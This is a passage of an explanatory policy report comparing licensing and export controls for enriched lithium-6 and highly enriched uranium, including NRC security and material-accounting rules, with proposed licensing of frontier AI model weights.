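# Licensing enriched nuclear materials and frontier AI model weights: which controls carry over?

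## What are enriched lithium-6, model weights and a licence?

Lithium-6 is a stable, naturally occurring form of the metal lithium. Thermonuclear weapons contain it, and companies developing fusion power want tonnes of it, so governments restrict its production and export. In recent years governments have also proposed, and briefly imposed, licences for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These licences control a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Lithium-6 is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and weapons uses, and much of the case for licensing weights rests on the claim that they are dual-use too. It is still unclear whether anyone can control a file, which can be copied perfectly, the way states control a metal.

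### Lithium-6 and enrichment

Atoms of the same element can differ in weight because their nuclei hold different numbers of neutrons. These variants, called isotopes, behave almost identically in chemical reactions but can behave very differently when a neutron strikes them. Natural lithium is about 7.5% lithium-6 and 92.5% lithium-7, according to *Lithium Enrichment Threatens to Curb Fusion Deployment* (Ward, Pearson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Eindhoven and Bristol that supplies much of the background here.

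Lithium-6, the rarer isotope, matters because it readily absorbs slow neutrons and then splits into helium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Lithium-7 can also yield tritium, but only from fast neutrons and much less readily. Physicists express the likelihood of such a reaction as a "cross-section", measured in barns. Ward and colleagues put the cross-section at roughly 1,000 barns for lithium-6 with slow neutrons and about 0.3 barns for lithium-7 with fast ones.

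Enrichment means raising the share of one isotope above its natural level. The best-known case is uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a reactor, and most commercial reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). Enrichment separates isotopes already in the raw material, which is expensive and takes specialised plant because isotopes of an element are so alike chemically. Anyone can buy ordinary lithium, which is used in large quantities in car batteries, but enriched lithium is scarce.

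Weapons programmes were the first large customers. A lithium-6 compound serves as fusion fuel in thermonuclear warheads, according to Physics Today's *DOE prepares major upgrade of its lithium-6 operations* (2018). The United States also exposes lithium-6 to neutrons in a power reactor to make tritium gas for its warheads. Weapons use requires enrichment up to 95%. The US government enriched lithium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until 1963. In 2018 it was still getting most of what it needed by recycling material from dismantled warheads, which is possible because lithium-6 does not decay.

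The fusion industry is interested in lithium because tritium decays, with a half-life of 12.33 years according to Nuclear Engineering International. Most fusion companies plan to burn a mixture of tritium and deuterium, a plentiful, heavy form of hydrogen. The *Fusion Supply Chain Report* (2025), from the US think tank SCSP, puts the tritium available worldwide at 25 to 30 kilograms, so a power station would have to make its own. The usual plan is to surround the reactor with a "breeding blanket", a layer containing lithium, so that neutrons from the fusion reaction turn some of the lithium into tritium.

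Each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the blanket has to produce at least one new tritium nucleus per neutron to break even. Ward and colleagues estimate that it must produce about 20% more than that to cover losses. This is hard to do with natural lithium in most designs, so designers typically assume lithium enriched to more than 50% lithium-6, often 60 to 90%, which is uncomfortably close to the weapons figure. A few concepts would use natural lithium, but none has been proven yet.

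The same study estimates that a plant producing one gigawatt of heat would consume only about 100 kilograms of lithium a year but would need about 100 tonnes of lithium-6 on site, including a spare blanket. The Oak Ridge plant produced about that much lithium-6 for the US arsenal in its decade of operation. Lithium-6 now sells for around $50,000 a kilogram, in small lots and mostly for medical purposes. At that price, one plant's stock would cost $5 billion, which is why fusion developers care so much about cheaper enrichment.

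A civilian market for enriched lithium is only beginning to form. In March 2026, Molten Salt Solutions signed agreements to supply two fusion companies, Type One Energy and Gauss Fusion (Fiedelholtz, 2026, *Molten Salt Solutions Signs Enriched Lithium Supply Agreements*). *Lithium enrichment for fusion power* reports that Britain wants a fusion industry but has no lithium-6 enrichment at process scale, and it calls on the government to clarify its export controls. Lithium-6, which is used in warheads, may therefore become an ordinary industrial input that private firms in many countries buy in bulk.

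### Model weights

Current AI models are neural networks, which are made of a very large number of simple calculating units connected in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Text or images go in as numbers, each layer transforms them according to its weights, and an answer comes out. Two models with the same layout but different weights will give different answers, so anyone who has the weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

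Developers set these numbers by training the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers feed the network examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the connections to improve the next output. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

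When training ends, the numbers are final and the developer saves them to a file. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, calls the weights "the end-product of that entire investment". Someone who obtains the file gets the benefit of the chips, the data and the engineering without paying for any of them. Someone who obtains enriched material likewise gets the benefit of the work that went into it, which is one reason people compare the two.

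Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters). *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the programmer Willison (2026), gives the download as 1.56 terabytes, so it would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. File size depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each weight. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes; at four bits, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Using fewer bits reduces the model's accuracy, though often not by much.

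Storing a model is much easier than running it. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kimi K3's successor, warns that a single machine with a consumer graphics card practically cannot run even the 1.4-terabyte version. Anyone who holds the weights needs to own or rent a cluster of expensive chips to run them. Regulators could therefore control the hardware as well as the weights, though many companies and universities already have suitable hardware.

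Most people who use AI never have access to the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them on its own machines and sells remote access through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can log requests, block some of them, close the account of anyone who misuses the service, or withdraw the model altogether.

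Anyone may download an open-weight model, run it in private and train it further for new purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* credits open weights with significant research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with few resources. But the developer cannot recall the file and does not see what users do with it. Safeguards are also easier to remove, because many of them exist only as patterns in the weights, which further training can change. *AI Security Priorities* describes the same danger with stolen closed weights, since the thief could strip the safeguards and pass an unrestricted version on to others.

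### What a licence does

A licensing law prohibits an act until an official body has examined an application and given permission. The permission carries conditions that the holder must keep meeting. Licensing is therefore stricter than a reporting duty, which lets people act as long as they tell the authorities, but less strict than a ban, which makes no exceptions. The applicant has to persuade the regulator. If they fail, the act stays illegal, and the regulator need not wait for harm to occur.

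A licence can permit production. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build and operate a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. World Nuclear News reported that the 16-month review covered safety, security and environmental protection, and that the licence allows the plant to produce up to 2,000 tonnes of natural-grade uranium a year from depleted stockpiles. Construction and operation remain subject to licence conditions and NRC inspection, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026).

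A possession licence covers holding an item, however the holder obtained it, and usually brings duties to guard and account for it. An order in the Paducah proceeding, the NRC's *In the Matter of Global Laser Enrichment, LLC* (2026), describes the company's application as one "to possess and use special nuclear material", the US legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium. One document can thus cover both making and holding, but the permissions are separable in principle. For example, a university with a research reactor needs permission to hold its fuel but has no interest in enriching any.

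An export licence applies when an item leaves the country or when technology passes to a foreign person. For example, a presentation published by ARPA-E (2021), the US Department of Energy's agency for early-stage energy research, lists lithium enriched in lithium-6 among the commodities under US export control. Export licensing does not by itself control a stock that stays in the country.

Unlike the other permissions, permission to release something to the public has no real counterpart for metals. A company that sells lithium-6 gives each customer a separate portion and eventually runs out, but a published file can be copied without limit. In early November 2026, Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, for anyone to deploy independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A release licence would have required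 the company to get permission before that upload. Whatever the law calls it, such an upload also makes the model available in every country with an internet connection, so release is hard to separate from export.

Software developers also use the word "licence" to mean the terms on which the owner of a work lets others use it. Kimi K3 comes with a licence of this kind. Willison quotes a clause under which a business must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if the business sells access to models and its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot wrote that condition to protect its income. A government licence is based on public law, and even the owner of the item needs one.

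The phrase "controlled substance" can cause a similar mix-up. Ward and colleagues write that "highly enriched <sup>6</sup>Li is a controlled substance" (<sup>6</sup>Li is lithium-6). In the nuclear setting, the phrase means a material whose production, transfer or export needs official permission. Many readers will know it from drug law, where it covers narcotics and other drugs that legislators sort into schedules by medical use and potential for abuse. Those schedules have nothing to do with lithium-6 or the psychiatric use of lithium salts. The Government of Canada's *Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations* (2000) use a similar term, "controlled nuclear substance", which they define by an attached list that begins with plutonium. Calling lithium-6 a controlled substance also makes it sound more tightly regulated than it is. Ward and colleagues add that states do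 not control it in the way they control the fissile isotopes of uranium.

### One place or many

All of these permissions developed around physical goods. A gram of lithium-6 can be in only one place at a time. A supplier that ships it no longer has it, and if a thief takes it, a careful inventory can reveal the loss. Making a second gram requires more raw lithium and another pass through an enrichment plant.

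Copying a file of model weights leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works equally well. The hundreds of millions of dollars were spent producing the first copy, and making another takes only some disk space and download time. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, as its weights came out, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot still had the original weights, and any provider running the model on its own machines needed its own copy.

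## What does the law require of those who make, hold or export enriched lithium-6?

Most of the law on lithium-6 concerns exports. A company that sends enriched lithium abroad may need a licence, and the main supplier governments have agreed on what to check before they grant one. A company that makes or stores the material at home has far fewer duties, and in the United States it does not appear to need a nuclear licence for either activity.

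### The international list

The export rules begin with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports. The group publishes two sets of guidelines (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Part 1 covers items with purely nuclear uses, and Part 2 covers dual-use items, including enriched lithium, certain high-strength steels and precision machine tools.

Member governments have agreed to apply Part 2 through their own laws, though it is not a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, circulates the text on the Group's behalf. The edition in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) lists 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, are not on the list.

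The lithium entry (2.C.9) applies to lithium whose share of lithium-6 is "greater than its natural isotopic abundance". It covers metal, alloys, compounds, mixtures, finished products that contain enriched lithium, and waste and scrap. The only exemption is for thermoluminescent dosimeters, the badges that record how much radiation a worker has received. Other entries cover plants and equipment for separating lithium isotopes (2.B.2) and the lithium targets that reactor operators irradiate to make tritium (2.A.4).

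Companies may still sell a listed item, but governments undertake to require a licence for it. They also undertake to refuse the licence if the item would go into nuclear explosives in any country other than the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, or if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to such a use or to nuclear terrorism.

To judge that risk, officials should consider whether the buyer's country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a similar agreement, accepts IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear work, and has export controls good enough to stop the item from being re-exported. They should also consider whether the buyer has a record of illegal procurement, whether the item suits the stated purpose, and whether that purpose suits the buyer.

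Before approving a sale, the supplier government should obtain two documents: the end user's statement of what it will use the item for and where, and an assurance that the item will not go into a "nuclear explosive activity" or an "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity". The second phrase means, roughly, running a reactor, enrichment plant or similar facility with uranium, thorium or plutonium outside IAEA inspection. If the buyer's country has not adopted the guidelines, the supplier should also secure a promise that nobody will pass the item to a third country without the supplier's consent.

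Both the assurance and the promise on resale extend to "any replica" of the item. This adds nothing for lithium-6, since nobody can replicate it without enriching more lithium, but it matters for equipment and designs, which a buyer can copy. The Group's members thus foresaw copying decades after the first nuclear exports and well before anyone proposed to license AI models. Their remedy was a promise from the buyer, which works only as long as the buyer keeps it or the supplier can find out that the buyer has broken it.

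The guidelines also apply to technology, meaning the know-how for developing, making or using a listed item. Governments should examine it as closely as the item itself. However, the controls do not cover technology or software already made available without restrictions on its further spread. A similar exemption for AI would exclude open-weight models once their developers had published them.

Governments should also have the power to stop unlisted goods headed for a weapons programme, under a "catch-all" control. Ordinary battery-grade lithium is not on the list, for example, but a government could still block a shipment if it learned that the buyer meant to enrich the lithium for warheads.

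### Where control begins

Control begins just above the natural level of lithium-6, which a note to the entry gives as about 7.5% of atoms, or 6.5% by weight. The percentage by weight is lower because a lithium-6 atom weighs about six atomic mass units and a lithium-7 atom about seven.

Lithium containing 8% lithium-6 and lithium containing 95% therefore come under the same entry. Lithium enriched to 60% for a fusion blanket has the same legal classification as lithium for a warhead. The list has no category for "highly enriched" lithium, which Ward and colleagues described as a controlled substance. The entry excludes natural lithium and lithium depleted in lithium-6. Some researchers have proposed grading lithium by enrichment, as regulators already do with uranium.

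This wording was the same in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) as in the 2019 edition. The Group announced another update to the list in July 2025, but entry 1C233 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026) still had the same starting point in August 2026. The eCFR is the US government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. Britain also follows the Group's list. ECJU's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025), a notice from the British export licensing office, lists six entries that the Group's decisions would change, and none concerns lithium.

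The US list also sets no minimum quantity for lithium-6, although it does for comparable materials. For instance, it exempts a device with less than one gram of helium-3 or less than 40 curies of tritium, and it requires a licence for certain tungsten parts only if they weigh more than 20 kilograms. The drafters evidently chose not to set a minimum for lithium-6, or for boron-10, another enriched isotope on the list.

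A simple rule like this is hard to evade by stopping just short of a higher threshold, but it also catches a lot of harmless equipment. The Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid*, a training guide on the classification of radiation detectors, explains that manufacturers increasingly use enriched lithium-6 to detect neutrons. They used to rely on helium-3, but demand is about 65 cubic metres a year and supply is only about 20. One product in the guide is a neutron detector chamber with enriched lithium metal sealed inside, designed for monitors that screen vehicles for smuggled nuclear material. The guide places detectors of this kind under 1C233, the same entry as the raw metal.

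### Three US agencies

The United States has put the Group's guidelines into law through three agencies, according to the NRC's short brochure *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, the NRC licenses nuclear equipment and material, and the Energy Department controls transfers of nuclear technology and assistance. All three regulate exports connected with lithium-6.

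| What the exporter sends | Main US rule | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched lithium, or products containing it | Commerce Control List, 1C233 | Commerce |
| Targets for making tritium | Commerce Control List, 1A231 | Commerce |
| Equipment for the mercury separation process | Commerce Control List, 1B233, and 10 CFR 110, Appendix N | Commerce or NRC |
| A complete lithium separation plant | 10 CFR 110, Appendix N | NRC |
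| Know-how for separating lithium isotopes | 10 CFR 810 | Energy |

eCFR's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* (2026) gives the NRC authority over exports of plants for separating lithium isotopes and components designed for them, but does not list lithium among the materials the NRC controls. Those materials are uranium, plutonium, thorium, radioactive by-products, and deuterium and very pure graphite for nuclear use. A US company would therefore apply to Commerce to export a kilogram of lithium-6 and to the NRC to export a plant for producing it.

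The division between the NRC and Commerce is unclear for individual pieces of equipment. The NRC's *Appendix N to Part 110* (2017) and Commerce's entry 1B233 list the same four items for separating lithium isotopes with mercury: exchange columns, pumps, electrolysis cells and evaporators. An exporter of a mercury pump might therefore have to ask which agency handles the application.

Entry 1B233 also describes equipment for two other methods, one based on ion exchange and one on chemicals such as crown ethers, which bind lithium selectively. Yet its table of licence requirements refers only to the mercury equipment. This is probably because the NRC handles the rest, since its appendix only gives examples and its authority extends to any component specially designed for a separation plant. Companies that hope to replace the mercury process would have to confirm this before selling their equipment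 abroad.

The NRC's regulations also define "export" as physically transferring equipment or material to someone in a foreign country. That definition works well for a separation plant but would not cover a file sent abroad over the internet. Separate Energy Department rules govern the spread of nuclear know-how.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a US company wants to sell two kilograms of lithium metal, enriched to 60% lithium-6, to a university laboratory in Singapore that is testing materials for a fusion blanket. At recent prices the order would be worth about $100,000.

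The company first classifies the goods. The metal falls under 1C233 because its share of lithium-6 is above the natural level. The exact figure of 60% doesn't matter at this stage. If the company had shaped the lithium into a target for making tritium, it would check 1A231 instead. Each entry lists the reasons for control, which for 1C233 are nuclear non-proliferation and anti-terrorism. For each reason, the exporter must check the first column under that heading in a chart of countries.

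The chart shows whether an export to a given country needs a licence. For nuclear non-proliferation items in the first column, it generally exempts members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A sale to a fusion company in Germany or Britain would therefore not normally need a licence on non-proliferation grounds, unless the seller knew of a forbidden use. Singapore is not a member, so the company has to apply. The entry rules out the usual exceptions for low-value shipments and for a favoured group of countries, so even a few grams would need a licence.

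In line with the guidelines, the laboratory would then state what it wants the lithium for and where it will keep it, and give an assurance that the lithium will not be used in nuclear explosives. In *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, estimated that the application form takes 43.8 minutes to complete.

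Commerce then reviews the case with the Departments of Energy, State and Defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the main factors for tritium targets, and they also apply to other items the United States controls for nuclear non-proliferation reasons. Officials consider whether the stated use makes sense for the buyer, how significant the item is for nuclear purposes, and what assurances the buyer has offered. They check whether anyone in the transaction has procured goods illegally, and whether the government has refused the buyer a licence or caught it diverting goods. They also consider the importing country's non-proliferation record.

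The level of enrichment plays almost no part in the legal definition, but it affects what officials decide. A fusion laboratory could easily explain an order for two kilograms at 60%, which would suit the usual blanket designs. It would have more trouble explaining an order for 500 kilograms at 95%, and a laboratory with no fusion programme would have more trouble explaining any order.

If the agencies approve, Commerce issues the licence and may attach conditions, such as limiting the lithium to the named site or barring resale without permission. If Singapore has not adopted the Group's guidelines, the US government should also have an assurance that the lithium will not move to a third country without US consent. The exporter must keep records of the sale for five years in case officials want to inspect them.

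An application to export a separation plant would go through the NRC instead. The Commission issues a "specific licence" to a named person after reviewing a form and supporting documents. Applicants must give complete and accurate information, and must tell the Commission within two working days if they identify anything with significant implications for public safety or national security.

Whichever agency grants the licence, its main safeguards apply before the metal is shipped. Once the metal is in Singapore, the US government relies largely on the laboratory's promises, the Singaporean authorities and any checks it can arrange. None of these rules requires the laboratory to report regularly to the US government on how much lithium remains.

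### Making and holding it at home

A company that never exports faces much lighter regulation. The NRC's domestic licences cover three classes of material, and lithium-6 fits none of them. The eCFR defines these classes for export purposes. "Special nuclear material" is plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium. "Source material" is unenriched uranium or thorium, including their ores. "Byproduct material" is mostly matter made radioactive in a reactor or particle accelerator. Lithium-6 is stable and cannot sustain a chain reaction.

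A US civilian therefore does not appear to need an NRC licence to possess enriched lithium, although ordinary safety rules for a reactive metal still apply. Importing it does not appear to require one either, since the Commission's import list covers only the same three classes of material and certain nuclear facilities.

The same seems true of production. Under the export regulations, a plant that separates isotopes counts as a "production facility" when it yields special nuclear material, and lithium-6 is not special nuclear material. Global Laser Enrichment needed a 16-month NRC review before it could build its uranium plant in Kentucky. A company that wanted to enrich lithium nearby would need environmental and safety permits but apparently no equivalent nuclear licence.

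The Energy Department's sites, which hold the lithium from dismantled warheads, follow separate internal rules. The department's order on nuclear material accounting, DOE O 474.2, appears to require sites to record and report their enriched lithium. The order binds only the department and its contractors, so it does not cover a private company with its own stock.

The law becomes much stricter once someone turns the lithium into tritium. Tritium is radioactive, and tritium from a reactor counts as byproduct material, so a US company generally needs a licence to hold it and must get NRC authorisation to export it. A fusion company could face detailed rules for the few kilograms of tritium in its plant and almost none for the hundred tonnes of lithium-6 that produce it. This makes some sense, because tritium is a radiation hazard and lithium-6 is not. US rules for holding these materials therefore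 depend more on their danger to health than on their usefulness in weapons.

### How tritium targets joined the list

Governments can add a control quickly when they agree on one, as they did for tritium targets. In a letter that the IAEA circulated in 2019, the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group called tritium a vital material in boosted fission weapons, which use a small fusion reaction to increase the yield of a fission bomb. Enriched lithium was already on the list, but the targets and their components had no separate entry.

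The United States acted alone at first. In 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, for sensitive items that no existing entry described. An item qualifies if it gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if there are foreign policy reasons to control it. On 8 August 2016 the Bureau added tritium targets and the technology for making them to the category. Exporters then needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and officials decided each application case by case. The only exception was a narrow one for shipments by or to the US government.

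Under the temporary category, the US government had a year to propose a permanent control to the relevant international group. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the proposal in June 2017, ten months after the first US rule. On 5 April 2018 the Bureau moved the targets into a permanent entry, 1A231, under a rule that took effect on the day of publication. The Bureau skipped the usual public consultation and 30-day delay because, it said, an exporter could use the interval to ship targets to a dangerous buyer. It also noted that nobody had commented on the 2016 rule.

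The 2016 definition covered targets containing any lithium, if they were designed for insertion in a reactor core. The permanent definition covers only targets with enriched lithium, but it extends to any kind of irradiation, including in a particle accelerator. The list of destinations requiring a license probably also became shorter, because the targets moved to the column of the country chart that generally exempts members of the Group. The United States thus gave up some of its own checks and in return got 47 other governments to control the same item.

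The episode is encouraging for anyone who wants to control a new technology quickly. The US government had a rule in force before it had an agreement, and the deadline kept the temporary rule from continuing indefinitely without one. But this was an easy case, because few organisations make tritium targets, hardly anyone sells them commercially, and no company objected. A similar rule for a product with millions of users would have met far more resistance.

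### Who checks for diversion?

Export licensing does little to control material that is never exported. For uranium and plutonium, IAEA safeguards fill much of that gap. States declare their stocks, and inspectors verify that nobody has diverted any to weapons. Lithium-6 is outside these safeguards because the IAEA's term "nuclear material" covers uranium, thorium and plutonium.

This affects the export assurances too. A buyer of lithium-6 promises not to use it in an unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity. As defined, that phrase covers a reactor only if it contains uranium, thorium, plutonium or similar material, which a fusion power plant normally would not. The buyer could therefore use the lithium in a plant that the IAEA never inspects and still keep its promise. Only the assurance about nuclear explosives would then restrict what the buyer did with the lithium.

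In September 2026, researchers in Manchester said that no UK regulator is responsible for preventing the diversion of fusion technologies, and they argued for more oversight. Britain licenses exports of the items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, so the gap they describe is mainly domestic. If enriched lithium or tritium went missing inside the country, it would be unclear who should have prevented it.

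Others argued in 2022 that export controls are sufficient for fusion. This view deserves serious consideration because lithium-6 cannot make a bomb on its own. A thermonuclear weapon needs a fission explosion to set it off, and a boosted weapon is itself a fission bomb, so both also need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Safeguards and physical security already concentrate on those materials. Inspecting lithium as well would cost money and burden a young industry, and a country that already had a fission weapon could still enrich its own lithium.

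The argument is also weakest for that last group of countries. A state that already has fission weapons and wants more powerful ones lacks the materials that a fusion industry would supply. If it built its own fusion plants and bought its lithium at home, it could divert some of that lithium without any export. It could also take tritium directly from the plants without diverting any lithium. Export controls might have slowed the plants' construction, but they would not reveal what happened inside them.

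Export controls alone are easier to defend for today's lithium-6 market than for the one that fusion companies hope to create. As long as suppliers sell lithium-6 only in small lots, export officials can review each foreign order and there is little to divert at home. A fusion plant with a hundred tonnes on site would have far more material that could be diverted.

More oversight would not be simple, however. To notice that 100 kilograms had gone missing from a stock of that size, an inspector would have to measure the contents of a hot, radioactive blanket to within about one part in a thousand and allow for the lithium the plant had used up. Fresh lithium in sealed containers would be much easier to weigh and count, so a regulator could start with deliveries and spare blankets.

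## What do the rules for highly enriched uranium add?

People who compare AI with nuclear materials usually mean uranium or plutonium, and rarely lithium. Above all, they mean highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235. For instance, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six systems of oversight against criteria from political theory. Five of them already govern AI, including the EU's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of leading laboratories. The sixth, included as an analogy, is the IAEA's nuclear inspection system. Since the IAEA does not inspect lithium, the analogy is with uranium and plutonium.

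Lithium-6 is no use to a bomb-maker without one of these materials, so governments have written rules for HEU that apply only partly, or not at all, to lithium-6. A company needs a licence just to hold HEU. It must also guard the material, vet the staff who handle it and keep accounts that a regulator can check. In most countries, international inspectors check the accounts too. A proposal to treat model weights "like nuclear material" could mean any of these duties, which serve quite different purposes.

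### A licence to hold it

In the United States the duties start with a possession licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material*, usually called Part 70, forbids anyone to "own, acquire, deliver, receive, possess, use, or transfer" plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium without permission from the NRC, with few exemptions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was stricter and gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country. The Energy Department, which manages the weapons stockpile, mostly falls outside Part 70 and follows its own rules.

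A licensee's duties depend on how much uranium-235 it holds and how enriched the uranium is. The NRC sorts holdings into three categories, with Category I the most sensitive.

| Enrichment | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more (HEU) | Over 15 g of uranium-235 | Over 1 kg | 5 kg or more |
| 10% to just under 20% | Over 1 kg | 10 kg or more | None |
| Above natural, under 10% | 10 kg or more | None | None |

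Plutonium and uranium-233 count for more. To test for Category I, the licensee adds up its holdings with this formula:

grams = uranium-235 in HEU + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

A laboratory with 4 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU and 500 grams of plutonium has a weighted total of 5,250 grams. That puts it in Category I, although neither material would do so alone.

Security requirements rise sharply at 20% enrichment. A company with 6 kilograms of uranium-235 is in Category III if the uranium is enriched to 19.9%, but at 20% it is in Category I and needs an armed response team. There is no such scale for lithium-6.

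### Guards, gates and staff

A Category I site has to be ready for an armed raid. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* requires at least three physical barriers between the outside world and the uranium. The perimeter alone needs two separate barriers with intrusion detectors between them. Material that could be used directly in a weapon generally has to be kept in a vault when nobody is processing it, inside containers that show any tampering. The vault has to delay thieves until guards arrive who can defeat them.

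The regulations set detailed requirements for those guards' weapons, fitness and training. Members of the Tactical Response Team carry a 9 mm pistol and, in nearly every case, a shotgun or semiautomatic rifle. Under the standard fitness test, they must run a mile in eight and a half minutes. In a normal year, each shift holds an exercise at least every four months. A third of the exercises are "force-on-force", in which one group plays the attackers, and the NRC observes one force-on-force exercise a year.

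Many of the rules deal with people who are allowed inside. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone enters an area containing the material, and they may go there only for work that requires it. Everyone wears a numbered picture badge, and guards search people for guns and explosives as they enter. Staff with access to Category I material and the people who transport it also need an NRC authorisation, which is granted after a federal background investigation.

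Vetting can fail, so licensees must also plan for a dishonest employee who has passed it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* requires checks that would expose falsified records even if the culprit were a senior manager, or if someone in accounting were colluding with someone with responsibilities in both accounting and security. The people who keep the accounts must be independent of the people who run production.

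How closely a plant must watch its material also depends on how easily a thief could carry it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, or Part 74, relaxes some deadlines for objects at least two metres long and sealed items weighing at least 50 kilograms, because nobody could carry one out unnoticed. For material that a person could conceal, the plant needs a test with at least a 95% chance of detecting, within three working days, a sudden loss of 5 kilograms from a process. For other material, the plant has a week to detect the loss.

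### Balancing the books

Accounting rules apply to much smaller quantities than the rules for armed guards. Anyone licensed to hold even one gram of uranium-235 must report on it to the government. When a licensee ships material, it files a report by the end of the next working day, and the recipient files its own within ten days, so officials can compare the two. A licensee that discovers a theft or loss must tell the NRC within an hour.

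Category I licensees must also measure their whole stock at least every six months. New Category I licensees must do this every two months until the NRC is satisfied with the results. Category II licensees must do it at least every nine months, and plants with large amounts of low-enriched uranium generally must do it at least once a year.

Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel from HEU starts with 100.0 kilograms of uranium-235. Over six months it receives 20.0 kilograms and ships 18.0 kilograms, so its records show 102.0 kilograms. Staff measure everything in the building and find 101.7 kilograms.

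100.0 + 20.0 − 18.0 − 101.7 = 0.3 kg

The NRC calls this figure the inventory difference, and the IAEA calls it "material unaccounted for". A thief may have taken the 0.3 kilograms, or it may be dust in the pipework. It may also never have existed, if an instrument read slightly high six months earlier. The IAEA expects some difference every time at plants that handle powders and liquids. The difference can also be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained uranium.

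To decide whether 0.3 kilograms is suspicious, the plant has to know how accurate its measurements are. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard error (a typical size of mistake) of 0.1%. That is 0.100 kilograms for the opening stock, 0.020 for receipts, 0.018 for shipments and 0.102 for the closing stock. Independent errors partly cancel, so the plant adds their squares and takes the square root:

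√(0.100² + 0.020² + 0.018² + 0.102²) ≈ 0.15 kg

The missing amount is therefore about twice the standard error. If nothing had gone missing, chance would still produce a difference that far from zero in about one inventory in 26. An inspector who raised the alarm at two standard errors (0.29 kilograms) would investigate. One who waited for three (0.44 kilograms) would not. Better or worse instruments would change the picture again:

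| Error in each measurement | Combined standard error | Three standard errors | Is 0.3 kg beyond three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.07 kg | 0.22 kg | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.15 kg | 0.44 kg | No |
| 0.2% | 0.29 kg | 0.87 kg | No |

Under the US rule, a licensee must investigate a difference in HEU that exceeds both three standard errors and 300 grams of uranium-235. A difference of 0.3 kilograms does not exceed 300 grams, so even the plant with the best instruments would not have to investigate, though it would if the difference were one gram larger.

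However, a plant could not avoid investigations by measuring badly, because the same rules require its standard error to stay below 0.1% of the "active inventory". In this example, the active inventory is the sum of the four figures, 239.7 kilograms, so the limit is 0.24 kilograms. The plant in the bottom row exceeds that limit and would have to report its poor accuracy. The limit is tighter in practice for a plant with a lot of sealed material, because the active inventory excludes any container that appears in both the opening and closing stock based on a single measurement.

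A limit stricter than three standard errors would cause more false alarms. If plants investigated everything beyond one standard error, about a third of inventories with nothing missing would set off an alarm, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. The more lenient limit lets some thefts go unnoticed. In the middle row, a theft of 0.3 kilograms would trigger the alarm only about one time in six, though a theft of 5 kilograms would almost certainly be detected.

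Someone could instead steal a little material in each period. The IAEA therefore adds up the differences over several periods, because honest errors tend to cancel over time while thefts accumulate. An instrument that always errs in the same direction also produces a trend, so US licensees must keep testing their instruments against known standards.

### Why large plants can hide small losses

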